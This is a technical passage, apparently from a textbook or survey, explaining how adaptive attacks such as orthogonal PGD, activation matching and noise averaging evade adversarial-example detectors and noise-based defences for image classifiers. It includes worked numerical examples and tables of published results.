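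Carlini and Wagner's attacks on the dropout detector show how a badly built joint loss can make a weak defence look strong. Their first attack put dropout uncertainty in the extra class of $G$, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the failure to the scale of the uncertainty. It is computed from probabilities that vary by several orders of magnitude, so no value of $c$ worked. They then succeeded by averaging the classifier's loss over many dropout settings.

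### When the two gradients conflict

Even with well-scaled terms, the joint loss can fail because the change that fools the classifier also raises the suspicion score. Take an image with two pixel values, and let $u$ and $v$ be the changes to them, each between −12 and 12. Suppose that

$$L = 10 - u, \qquad s = 0.8u - 0.6v - 2$$

The network outputs "frog" when $L$ is zero or less, and the detector flags the image when $s$ is positive. The clean image, at $(0,0)$, has a score of −2 and passes.

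Raising $u$ to 10 changes the label, but it also raises the score to 6. The attacker can compensate by raising $v$. At $(10,12)$ the network outputs "frog" and the score is −1.2, so the attack succeeds.

Minimising the joint loss leads to a different point, which depends on the weight. With any weight below 1.25, the minimum is at $(12,12)$, where the label is wrong but the score is 0.4 and the detector flags the image. With any weight above 1.25, it is at $(-12,12)$, where the score of −18.8 is far too low to be flagged but the network still labels the image "truck". At exactly 1.25, $u$ has no effect on the sum. An attacker who takes small steps and stops at the first success can find a solution before reaching the minimum, but only with weights between about 0.71 and 1.25.

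Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this problem "perturbation waste". The attack uses its limited changes on a goal it has already met while the other remains unmet. They add that because real networks aren't linear, a weight that works at the start of a search may not work at the end.

Their first remedy, selective PGD, removes the weight. Each step lowers only the classifier's loss if the network doesn't yet give the target label, and only the suspicion score if it does. In the example, the attack moves right to $(10,0)$, then up and to the left to lower the score. The first such step restores the label "truck", so the next step has to go right again. The attack therefore zigzags upwards, with each step partly reversing the one before.

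Orthogonal PGD removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal. The attacker moves the image against the direction

$$d = \begin{cases} \nabla L - \dfrac{\nabla L \cdot \nabla s}{\lVert \nabla s\rVert^2}\,\nabla s & \text{if the label is not yet } t \\[2ex] \nabla s - \dfrac{\nabla s \cdot \nabla L}{\lVert \nabla L\rVert^2}\,\nabla L & \text{if the label is } t \end{cases}$$

In the example, $\nabla L = (-1, 0)$ and $\nabla s = (0.8, -0.6)$, so the first case gives $d = (-0.36, -0.48)$. The image moves up and to the right, and its score stays at −2 up to $(9,12)$. The limit then stops $v$ from rising, while $u$ continues to 10. The attack reaches $(10,12)$ without using a weight or triggering the detector.

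The attack would stall if the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, because nothing would remain of the step. When they are nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.99, 14% of the step's length remains, and the attacker can take more or larger steps.

Bryniarski and colleagues tested both methods on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. They chose a random wrong label for each image and measured the bypass rate with the threshold set for 5% false positives. The table covers pixel changes of at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 255.

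| Detector | Bypass rate in the original paper | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | not tested | 98.8% |

When the limit rose to the more usual 8 out of 255, every rate was at least 99.6%. Even if the operator had rejected half of all clean images, the better method would have succeeded in at least 62% of attempts against each detector.

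Two of the four detectors read hidden activations. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the activations of the fully connected layers, much as Metzen and colleagues did with convolutional ones. In the Honeypot defence, the defender plants small, easily exploited patterns during training and records the average activations they cause. The detector then flags any image whose activations resemble that record. FGSM exploits the planted patterns, and the detector's AUC against it was 0.994. But an attacker who accounts for the resemblance during the search can look for a misclassified image that avoids the planted patterns.

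The orthogonal method did much worse than the selective one on Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller limit, possibly because the projection removes the shared part of the two gradients even when they agree, discarding steps that would have helped with both goals. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying the method without checking that it suits the defence.

### Detectors without usable gradients

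Some detectors include a step that blocks useful gradients. The steganalysis detector in the table rounds the differences between neighbouring pixels, then counts how often certain differences occur. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded values the same, so the gradient is zero. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the counts with a smooth approximation, trained their own detector on it, and followed that detector's gradients.

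Nearest-neighbour detectors have the same property. In *Deep Latent Defence*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) combined one with an adversarially trained classifier. They attached small networks, called encoders, to the first three layers of an MNIST classifier and the first two of an SVHN classifier. Each encoder compresses a layer's activations into 10 numbers for MNIST or 100 for SVHN, and is trained to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart.

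The detector finds the ten training images nearest to the new image in each encoder's output. As in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, it counts the neighbours whose labels differ from the network's prediction, and it flags the image if the total across encoders is too high. Suppose the network labels an altered 3 as an 8, and seven of its ten neighbours in one encoder are 3s while the other three are 8s. A small change to the image will probably leave that encoder's count at seven, so the attacker can't tell which changes would help lower it.

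Zizzo and colleagues first attacked the classifier together with versions of it that ran through the encoders. This largely failed: on MNIST, the system correctly labelled or flagged 96.54% of the images. They then replaced the count with a distance that has a gradient. For each image that already fools the classifier, the attacker finds the centroid, or average position, of the wrong class in each encoder's output and pulls the image towards it:

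$$x^{t+1} = x^{t} + \alpha_1 \nabla J_{CE}(x^{t}, y) - \alpha_2 \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla J_{cnt}^{(i)}(x^{t}, y_t)$$

The classifier's loss for the correct label $y$ is $J_{CE}$, and $J_{cnt}^{(i)}$ measures the distance in encoder $i$ to the centroid of the wrong class $y_t$. An altered 3 that lies close to the centroid of the 8s should have mostly 8s as neighbours. The attacker needs training data to compute the centroids, and Zizzo and colleagues provided all of it. They fixed $\alpha_1$ at 0.01 and found that $\alpha_2 = 15$ gave the strongest attack. Pulling the images harder towards the centroid made them less suspicious, but the classifier then labelled more of them correctly.

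They measure robustness as the share of attacked images that the classifier labels correctly or the detector flags. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Dataset and attack | Labelled correctly | Robustness | Mislabelled images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, oblivious PGD | 91.20% | 97.56% | 72% |
| MNIST, adaptive | 92.65% | 95.62% | 40% |
| SVHN, oblivious PGD | 22.59% | 79.69% | 74% |
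| SVHN, adaptive | 28.89% | 51.32% | 32% |

On MNIST, most of the robustness comes from the adversarially trained classifier, and the detector adds three percentage points against the adaptive attack. On SVHN, almost half of the adaptive attacks succeed, even though the detector rejects 10.02% of clean images, compared with about 2% on MNIST.

The reported AUCs under adaptive attack, 0.982 for MNIST and 0.811 for SVHN, sound better than catching 40% of attacks at 2% false positives. A detector with that catch rate can have an AUC of at most 0.988, so to reach the MNIST figure it would have to catch nearly all the other attacks at a slightly looser threshold. The AUC probably also counts correctly labelled images as caught.

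The result shows only that the defence kept much of its strength against this attack. An image only needs to reach a place where enough of its neighbours belong to the wrong class, so aiming for that class's centroid can waste perturbation. An attacker could aim for the nearest training images of the wrong class instead, or stop pulling once the count falls below the threshold. The 51.32% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the defence's robustness.

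### Matching clean activations

An attacker can also ignore the detector's rule and copy the activations of a clean image. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) used this against a combined classifier and detector for CIFAR-10, both of which worked from features $\Phi(x)$ computed by a standard network. The attack picks a clean image $x_t$ of another class and minimises

$$\lVert \Phi(x') - \Phi(x_t)\rVert_2^2$$

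When an altered image of a truck has nearly the same features as an image of a real frog, the classifier labels it "frog" and the detector gives it nearly the same suspicion score as the frog image. The attack succeeded every time.

The attacker can instead make the altered image's activations resemble those of clean images in general. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) fits a Gaussian mixture to the activations of normal medical images and pushes the altered image's activations towards it. With each pixel value allowed to change by at most 1/256, this weakened Mahalanobis, LID and neural-network detectors more than copying a single image's activations did.

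Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, designed their attack to beat detectors that examine a whole batch of images. Such a detector can pick up a shift too small to see in one image, but it assumes that the batch is either all clean or all adversarial. Their statistical indistinguishability attack alters many images together and minimises

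$$\gamma \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{MMD}_i\left(X_g,\, X_0+\Delta\right) + \sum_{j} L\left(x_j+\delta_j,\, t_j\right)$$

$X_0$ is the set of original images, $\Delta$ contains their perturbations $\delta_j$, and $t_j$ is the wrong label chosen for image $j$. The guide set $X_g$ contains clean images to which the network gives these wrong labels. Maximum mean discrepancy, $\mathrm{MMD}_i$, compares the activations of the two sets at layer $i$. It is near zero when activations from different sets are, on average, as similar as activations from the same set. The attack used 200 PGD steps on batches of 250 images, with changes of up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

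Kaya and colleagues first matched only one layer of a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. SAMMD, a detector that applies an MMD test to the last hidden layer, had always recognised ordinary attacks from batches of 50 or fewer adversarial images. When the attack matched the last hidden layer, SAMMD recognised only 1% of batches of 100. Similar tests at earlier layers, up to the 14th of the 17 that Kaya and colleagues numbered, still recognised between 80% and 100%. When the attack matched the 5th layer instead, detection fell to 3% at that layer but stayed at 100% at the 14th.

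Matching activations at one layer isn't enough, because the same changes to the image can produce strange activations at other layers. Images that are close together at one layer may be far apart at another. For each photograph of a ship, Kaya and colleagues ranked photographs of horses by their distance from it. The rankings at layers 2 and 5 had a correlation of 0.77, but those at layers 2 and 14 had a correlation of only 0.16.

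Matching all the layers at once removed this weakness. The network gave 97% of the images their target labels, and no layer's test recognised more than 3% of batches of 100. The weight $\gamma$ again trades the two goals against each other:

| Weight $\gamma$ | Images given the target label | Batches of 300 that SAMMD recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

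Four detectors that examine one image at a time also performed worse on these images, although the attack wasn't tailored to any of them. The next table shows the percentage of clean images each detector must reject to catch 95% of attacks, compared with 95% of clean images for random guessing.

| Detector | Clean images rejected, PGD | Clean images rejected, matched images |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 40% | 95% |
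| I-defender | 34% | 92% |
| The Odds Are Odd (adds noise to the input) | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA (nearest neighbours at all layers) | 83% | 90% |

The result for JTLA says less than the others, because it was already poor against ordinary PGD.

The batch detector, SAMMD, improved with much more data. With 2,000 adversarial images, half to tune the test and half to run it, it recognised 78% of batches, with 4% false alarms. The best test on a single layer recognised only 27% with 1,000 images. To detect this attack reliably, a defender would have to collect well over 1,000 images from it and know that they belonged together. Mixing in clean images would make the difference between the batch and clean data even smaller.

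### Must adversarial inputs have unusual activations?

For standard image classifiers, the evidence is against the assumption that latent-space detectors rely on, that adversarial images inherently produce unusual activations. Oblivious attacks, which ignore the detector, often do produce them, but the difference mostly disappears when the attacker adds a penalty for it to the attack's objective. Carlini and Wagner concluded in 2017 that researchers knew of no intrinsic property separating adversarial examples from ordinary images, and later attacks on hidden layers support that conclusion.

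The attack by Kaya and colleagues works even on images from outside the classifier's classes. A detector called ReAct normally had to reject 19% of CIFAR-10 images to catch 95% of house-number photographs. After the attack changed pixel values by at most 0.01, ReAct had to reject 95% of CIFAR-10 images to catch the same share, which is no better than chance.

However, activations can look ordinary at each layer and still form an unusual combination. In one of Kaya and colleagues' examples, the attack altered an image of a candle so that the network labelled it "bow tie". The altered image's nearest clean image was an orange at layer 7, a lampshade at layer 12 and a bow tie at layer 17. A real bow tie might not show that sequence, so a detector that compares layers might catch the attack. JTLA combines evidence from all layers and did badly, but it was too weak against ordinary attacks for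 this result to show whether comparing layers can work.

An attacker also needs to be able to change the input enough to produce ordinary activations. When Kaya and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network with the usual limit of 0.03, only 42% of the images fooled the network, and SAMMD detected 37% of batches of 300. When they raised the limit to 0.07, 82% of the images fooled the network, but SAMMD's detection rate rose only to 46%. SAMMD did better than on the standard network, where it had detected 6% of batches, but it still missed most batches.

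Attackers who can't read the target network succeed less often. Images that Kaya and colleagues made for one 50-layer ResNet fooled another only 46% of the time. The test on the best layer detected 84% of batches of 100 images, compared with 3% when the attacker had full access. Matching the activations of one network doesn't guarantee a match in another, even one of the same design.

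## Defences that add noise to the network

An attacker who optimises an image against a detector has to predict how the network will respond to it. Defenders can make this harder by adding random noise to the image or to the hidden activations. Some flag an input if the noise changes the network's output in a suspicious way. Others use the noise to make the attacker's gradients unreliable.

### Testing an input with noise

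Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built a detector on the fact that adversarial images are less stable under noise than clean ones. Noise strong enough to restore the right label would also cause too many errors on clean images, so they looked for a subtler effect, a shift in the network's scores towards the image's original class when noise is added.

Suppose the network labels image $x$ as class $y$. For every other class $z$, the log-odds are the difference between the two logits, $f_{y,z}(x) = f_z(x) - f_y(x)$. They are negative, because $y$ has the highest logit. The detector adds noise $\eta$ to the image and measures how much they change:

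$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta) = f_{y,z}(x+\eta) - f_{y,z}(x)$$

Noise affects some pairs of classes more than others, so the detector subtracts the average change for clean images, divides by the standard deviation, and averages the result over many noise draws. It flags the image if the final value exceeds a threshold for any class $z$.

Suppose an image of a truck has been altered so that its logit is 12 for "frog" and 8 for "truck". The log-odds of "truck" against "frog" are then −4. With noise, the logits average 10 and 9.5, so the log-odds rise by 3.5 to −0.5. If the same log-odds rise by an average of 0.5 for clean images of frogs, with a standard deviation of 1, the altered image's standardised value is (3.5 − 0.5) / 1 = 3, and a threshold of 2 would flag it. A real frog whose log-odds rise from −4 to −3.6 has a standardised value of −0.1 and passes.

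The test uses only logits, but it also measures how noise moves the hidden activations. Because the last layer is linear, the change in log-odds equals $(w_z - w_y)\cdot(\phi(x+\eta)-\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ gives the activations of the last hidden layer and $w_y$ and $w_z$ are the weights for the two classes. A large value means that noise moves the activations in the direction from "frog" to "truck".

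Roth and colleagues found that adversarial images were farther from the nearest class boundary than clean ones, at an average distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27, so closeness to a boundary would not make them easier to disturb. But an adversarial image was about 13 times closer to its original than to any other image in the dataset, so the researchers expected noise to move its activations back towards the original class.

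On CIFAR-10, the test caught 99.1% of PGD images on a wide ResNet while flagging 0.2% of clean images. On five ImageNet networks, it caught at least 99.6%, with false-positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. The test did much worse against ordinary PGD when Kaya and colleagues tried it on their own network.

Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the noise. At each PGD step, the attacker averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, to find a wrong label that would survive the noise. Detection on the wide ResNet fell to 71.4%, at a false-positive rate of 4.5%. They also tried computing gradients through the test, but the averaging attack worked better.

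### How attackers passed the test

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* explains why that attack fell short. Before standardisation, the detector's statistic for class $z$ is the sum of two terms:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[f_z(x+\eta) - f_y(x+\eta)\right]}_{\text{log-odds with noise}} + \underbrace{f_y(x) - f_z(x)}_{\text{lead without noise}}$$

An attack that makes the smallest possible change ends close to the boundary, so the lead without noise is small and noise easily reverses it. PGD keeps increasing the lead, even when it averages over noise. In the example, it might give "frog" a lead of 30 without noise and 20 with it. The label would be very stable, but the detector would still flag the image because the log-odds would change by 10. To pass, the altered truck needs a lead similar to a real frog's both with and without noise.

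The paper's attack therefore picks a clean image of another class and matches its logits. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A version of the detector that used more compute, with ten kinds of noise and thousands of draws per image, caught 10%. When the attack also matched the logits under noise, detection fell to 0%, below the false-positive rate.

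Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently developed nearly the same attack. For each class, they computed the average logits of clean images, once with noise and once without, then optimised each adversarial image to match both averages. They attacked the original test and a stronger version, a small network trained on the logits with and without noise. The table shows the share of attacks that each version detected on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false-positive rate, for one noise strength.

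| Detector | Attack that ignores the noise | Attack averaged over noise | Attack that matches logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds test | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| Network trained on logits | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% |

After training on the logit-matching attacks, the network detected 62.7% of them. Adding the new detector's loss to the attack reduced detection to 1.7%. After 25 rounds of attacking and retraining, the detector caught 83.1% of the logit-matching attacks but only 2.9% of attacks aimed at the retrained detector.

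### Choosing a detector at random

A defender can also randomise which detector examines an input. RAID, a detector by Eniser and colleagues, compares each neuron's average activation on clean and adversarial images and keeps the half of the neurons whose averages differ most. It then picks 64 of these at random and trains a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, on their activations. The extended version, P-RAID, trains 32 such forests on different random sets of neurons and picks one at random for each input.

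Against oblivious attackers, the two versions had AUCs within 0.01 of each other. A CIFAR-10 detector trained and tested on six attacks had an AUC of 0.96, but at the threshold RAID used, it flagged 34% of clean images and 99% of adversarial ones. A detector trained only on $L_\infty$ attacks had an AUC of 0.54 against $L_2$ attacks.

Eniser and colleagues argue that P-RAID resists adaptive attacks because an attacker would have to fool every forest in the pool. The pool can be as large as the defender likes, and an image optimised against one forest may fail against another that reads different neurons. They call this a "theoretical benefit" but did not run an adaptive attack.

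The neuron sets differ a lot. In the CIFAR-10 network, about 1,100 neurons remain after filtering, so two random sets of 64 share only about four on average. But all the forests read activations from the same network. If an attacker makes the activations at every layer resemble those of a clean image, as Kaya and colleagues did, all the forests, however many there are, get ordinary-looking inputs. Carlini and Wagner had also found that most images made to fool one copy of Metzen's detector fooled a second copy.

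Choosing a forest at random also means that an attacker may succeed by resubmitting the same image. Suppose an adversarial image passes a quarter of the forests. If the attacker submits it ten times and the system picks a forest at random each time, the image has a 94% chance of getting through at least once. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes this weakness in a different randomised defence, which mislabelled even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An operator could use the same forest every time an image is submitted or block repeated submissions, but an attacker could change a few pixels slightly between tries.

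### Noise as an obstacle

Adding noise during training is an old way to make networks less sensitive to small changes, but it does little against adversarial examples because random noise almost never resembles an optimised perturbation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) tested it by randomly shifting every pixel of the training images, and called such noise "very inefficient at preventing adversarial examples".

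Later defences also kept the noise on after training. He, Rakin and Fan (2019), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, added noise to a layer's activations or weights every time the network ran:

$$\tilde{v}_i = v_i + \alpha\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $v_i$ is one activation or weight, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all such values in the layer. The network learns the factor $\alpha$ for each layer along with its other parameters. With ordinary training, every $\alpha$ shrank below 0.01, because noise makes the training images harder to fit. He and colleagues therefore combined the method with adversarial training and gave clean and attacked images equal weight in the loss. Several early layers then kept much more noise in a version that added it to the weights, with one $\alpha$ reaching 0.77.

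The next table shows the accuracy of a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 under a seven-step PGD attack that can change each pixel value by at most 8, the usual limit. For the last column, He and colleagues switched the noise off after training.

| Training | Clean images | Under PGD, noise on | Under PGD, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 83.8% | no noise used | 39.1% |
| With noise on activations | 85.2% | 43.8% | 33.9% |
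| With noise on weights | 84.9% | 45.9% | 31.5% |

With the noise turned off, the networks trained with it were less robust than one trained without it, so the benefit comes from noise present during the attack. The noise may make the network's predictions more stable, which would help against any attacker, or it may only give PGD misleading gradients, which an attacker could correct.

Other researchers have changed the location and shape of the noise. The University of Tokyo's *Brain inspires more robust AI* (2023) describes work by Jumpei Ukita and Kenichi Ohki, who designed an attack that succeeds even when noise is added to a network's inputs. Its images are far from the originals in pixel values but close to them in a hidden layer, and the network still mislabels them. Adding noise to the deeper layers made the network less vulnerable. The university calls this the first use of random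 noise in a network's inner layers, although He and colleagues had published a defence that did this four years earlier. It also states that the defence works only against this kind of attack, and Ukita expects that future attackers may find ways around the noise.

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) tested its own method, which pools hidden features over an ensemble, alongside a defence based on "feature-space stochasticity", apparently Ukita and Ohki's. Adding the new method to the older defence raised its score only from 8.13 to 8.56. The new method alone did better than the older defence against attacks whose changes were kept within a fixed limit.

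*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) uses structured noise. It measures how activations differ between clean and modified images and draws noise with the same covariance, so the noise is strongest in the directions attacks tend to move the activations. This worked better than unstructured noise against a wide range of attacks, but the benefit depended on the layer and the noise strength. The results for Square, an attack that uses no gradients, didn't follow the pattern of the other attacks. The paper doesn't establish whether Square is an exception or whether attacks with and without access to the network generally differ. Such a difference can be a sign that a defence interferes with gradients, so it needs further testing.

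### Averaging over the noise

A white-box attacker doesn't know which noise the defender will draw next, but does know its distribution. The attacker can therefore run a copy of the network $K$ times on the same image, with fresh noise $r_i$ each time, and average the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[L_r(x)\right] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \nabla_x L_{r_i}(x)$$

$L_r$ is the attacker's loss when the network runs with noise $r$. The attacker uses this method, called expectation over transformation, to find an image that succeeds on average over the noise.

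Each gradient is the true average plus a random error with variance $s^2$. The errors are independent, so the sum of $K$ of them has variance $Ks^2$. Dividing the sum by $K$ divides its variance by $K^2$, so the error in the average has variance $s^2/K$ and standard deviation $s/\sqrt{K}$.

Suppose the true gradient for one pixel value is 1, and the error in a single draw is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. The table shows how often PGD, which follows only the gradient's sign, would move that value the wrong way, and how many gradients a 100-step attack would need.

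| Draws per step, $K$ | Standard deviation of the error | Wrong direction | Gradients for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 42% | 100 |
| 25 | 1 | 16% | 2,500 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 10,000 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.003% | 40,000 |

Halving the error takes four times as many draws. This can make a large evaluation slow, but an attacker who needs only one image can usually run enough draws, and can run them in parallel. If the defence also uses many draws for each input, as the log-odds test does, the defender has to run them for every user's image.

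Averaging gradients also works against some defences that don't use random noise. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* attacked a network that sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero. Tiny changes to an image change which activations survive, so the loss jumps up and down and its gradient at any one point is useless. The attack added noise to the image and averaged 20,000 gradients at each of 100 steps. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version of the network from a claimed 50.0% under attack to 0.16%.

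### What the usual checks can miss

A defence has obscured gradients (also called obfuscated or masked gradients) if it makes gradients uninformative without removing the adversarial examples. He and colleagues tested their method against five warning signs listed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*:

- A one-step attack works better than an iterative one.
- Attacks without access to the network work better than white-box attacks.
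- An attack with no limit on the changes fails to reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks don't.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make attacks more successful.

He and colleagues report that their method shows none of these signs. That rules out gradients that are useless throughout, but not gradients that are noisy and right on average. With such gradients, PGD can still beat a one-step attack, do better with a looser perturbation limit, and succeed every time with no limit. But within the usual limit, it would find fewer adversarial examples than an attack that averages gradients over several noise draws per step. He and colleagues report no such attack, so it isn't clear how much of their improvement would remain against one.

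The evidence on attacks made without access to the defended network is also weak. He et al. made adversarial images on an adversarially trained network, and a network with noisy activations classified 74.7% of them correctly. However, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claimed accuracy below about 50%, and the accuracies claimed here are below that level.

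He and colleagues also argue that if noisy gradients were protecting the network, PGD would eventually succeed with more steps. Accuracy stopped falling after about 40 steps and stayed above that of ordinary adversarial training even at 100. But extra steps don't replace averaging when the step size is fixed. For the pixel value from the table, with a limit of 8 and steps of 2, suppose the upper limit is best for the attack. With one draw per step, 42% of the steps go the wrong way, and the value is at the upper limit only about 29% of the time, however long the attack runs. With 100 draws per step, it is there about 98% of the time. Accuracy could therefore level off after 40 steps even if noise were still misleading the attack.

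Roth and colleagues tested their log-odds detector with an attack that averaged over 100 draws of the noise, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* found no clear warning signs in their evaluation. The attack failed because its objective was wrong for the detector, and more draws wouldn't have helped.

### Attackers who can only send queries

Noise hinders attackers more when they can't run a copy of the network. Many online services keep their models secret, so an attacker has to submit images and learn from the outputs. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence for this case that adds Gaussian noise to chosen hidden layers for each query and needs no retraining.

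Some of these attackers see the network's scores, so they can compute the margin $m$, the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and try to push it below zero. A random-search attack proposes a small random change to the image and keeps it if the margin falls. If the network adds noise, the margin may fall or rise by chance, so the attacker sometimes keeps a bad change or rejects a good one.

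Let the attacker's proposed changes have variance $\mu$ per pixel value and the defender's noise have variance $\nu$ per activation. Nguyen and colleagues approximate the network as linear over such small changes. Under that approximation, the probability of a wrong decision is

$$p = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\nu}{\mu}}\;\frac{\lVert\nabla_h m\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_x m\rVert}\right)$$

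where $\nabla_h m$ and $\nabla_x m$ are the gradients of the margin with respect to the activations and the image. The 2 is there because the attacker compares two queries, each with its own noise. The expression in the large brackets is the typical effect of the noise divided by the typical effect of the proposed change. If it is 1, a quarter of the attacker's decisions are wrong. If it is 3, about 40% are, and the share can never exceed 50%, which is no better than guessing.

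The defender can also use the formula to choose a layer, because the noise has more effect where the margin's gradient with respect to the activations is large. In a VGG19 network on CIFAR-10, the ratio of the two gradients rose after Nguyen and colleagues moved images one step towards being adversarial. They conclude that the defence gets stronger during an attack, but they simulated only that one step.

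Other attackers see only the predicted label and search for the shortest distance from the input at which it changes. Noise makes the label flip at random near the decision boundary, so these attackers misjudge the distance.

Averaging works here too, but the attacker needs more queries. If the effect of the noise is three times that of the proposed change, sending each image nine times reduces the ratio to 1 and the share of wrong decisions from 40% to 25%. Sending it 100 times reduces the share to about 9%. A service can make this harder by limiting queries or charging for them, and many near-identical images may also look suspicious.

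Nguyen and colleagues assume that the noisy network's average output equals the original network's output, and they count an attack as successful if it fools the average. Under these assumptions, every adversarial image for the original network also works against the noisy one. An attacker who gets hold of the parameters can switch the noise off and run PGD as usual.

### When noise gives a proof

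In randomised smoothing, the defender runs the classifier on many noisy copies of an image and outputs the most common label. With Gaussian noise, the method has a mathematical guarantee that holds even against an attacker who knows the whole network and has unlimited computing power. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard form of this result in 2019.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel value. The classifier gives the most common label with probability at least $p_A$ and any other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then no change to the image with an $L_2$ length below

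$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the smoothed label. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is $0.25 \cdot 2.56 \approx 0.64$.

The proof considers all classifiers with the same probabilities and finds the one that a given shift of the image would hurt most. With two classes, this worst-case classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the "truck" side of a flat boundary, the image must be $1.28\sigma = 0.64$ away from it. Moving the image 0.64 towards the boundary puts it on the boundary, where the two labels are equally common among the noisy copies. Any other classifier with the same probabilities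 can tolerate at least as large a shift.

The defender has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of copies, which also limits the radius. If all 1,000 copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.993. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_B = 1 - p_A$, that gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 copies, the radius would rise only to about 1.9.

These radii are small compared with the attacks in most detector papers. An attack that changes each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 8 on the 255-point scale has an $L_2$ length of about 1.74 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 covers such an attack only if it changes each value by about 3 or less. More noise can increase the radius but also makes the images harder to classify. An earlier defence obtained guarantees from noise through differential privacy, a technique for protecting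 personal data. In the results listed by He and colleagues, it classified 87% of clean images correctly but only 25% under PGD, compared with 46.1% under PGD for an adversarially trained network of a different design.

A defender can apply the same theorem to noise in a hidden layer, but the guarantee then covers changes to that layer's activations rather than to the input. This would help against an attacker who can write to those activations. In split inference, for example, the server could run the rest of the network several times, adding fresh noise to the activations it receives each time, and take the most common label. If the radius is 0.64, an attacker on the connection would have to alter the activations by at least that much to change the smoothed label.

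An attacker's change to the image may cause a much larger change in the activations. If the layers before the noise can stretch a change by up to a factor of 20, a guaranteed radius of 0.64 in the activations guarantees only 0.032 in the image. The defender needs a proven upper limit on this stretching, and simple limits for deep networks tend to be very loose. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, multiplying their limits gives a factor of 1,024 and a guaranteed radius of about 0.0006 in the image. The true factor is probably much smaller, since the layers are unlikely to all stretch the same change as much as they can, but the defender would have to prove a lower limit.

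Smoothing a detector's verdict doesn't solve the problem either. If a smoothed detector accepts a clean truck with a guaranteed radius of 0.64, it also accepts every altered truck within that distance, including any that the classifier labels "frog". The classifier itself therefore has to be robust within that radius, which would make the detector unnecessary there.

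## Training detectors against adaptive attackers

Many trained detectors learn from a fixed set of adversarial images. An adaptive attacker can look for images unlike any in that set. Carlini and Wagner always evaded two such detectors, and on CIFAR-10 their changes to the images were less than 5% larger than those in an attack on the classifier alone.

A defender can attack the detector while training it, as in adversarial training for classifiers. Sterneck and colleagues trained their detector against altered activations, while the methods below train against altered images.

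### Attacking the detector in every batch

The classifier stays frozen throughout. For each batch of clean images $x$, the defender runs an adaptive attack against the classifier and the current detector, which gives altered images $x'$. The defender then updates the detector's parameters $\phi$ to lower

$$-\log\left(1 - D_\phi(x)\right) - \log D_\phi(x')$$

where $D_\phi$ is the detector's estimate of the probability that an image is adversarial. The next batch faces a slightly different detector, so the attack finds different images, even for a photograph it has altered before.

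Metzen and colleagues trained their small network this way in 2017. Their attack extends the basic iterative method:

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\left\{x_n + \alpha\left[(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x J_{\mathrm{cls}}\right) + \sigma\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x J_{\mathrm{det}}\right)\right]\right\}$$

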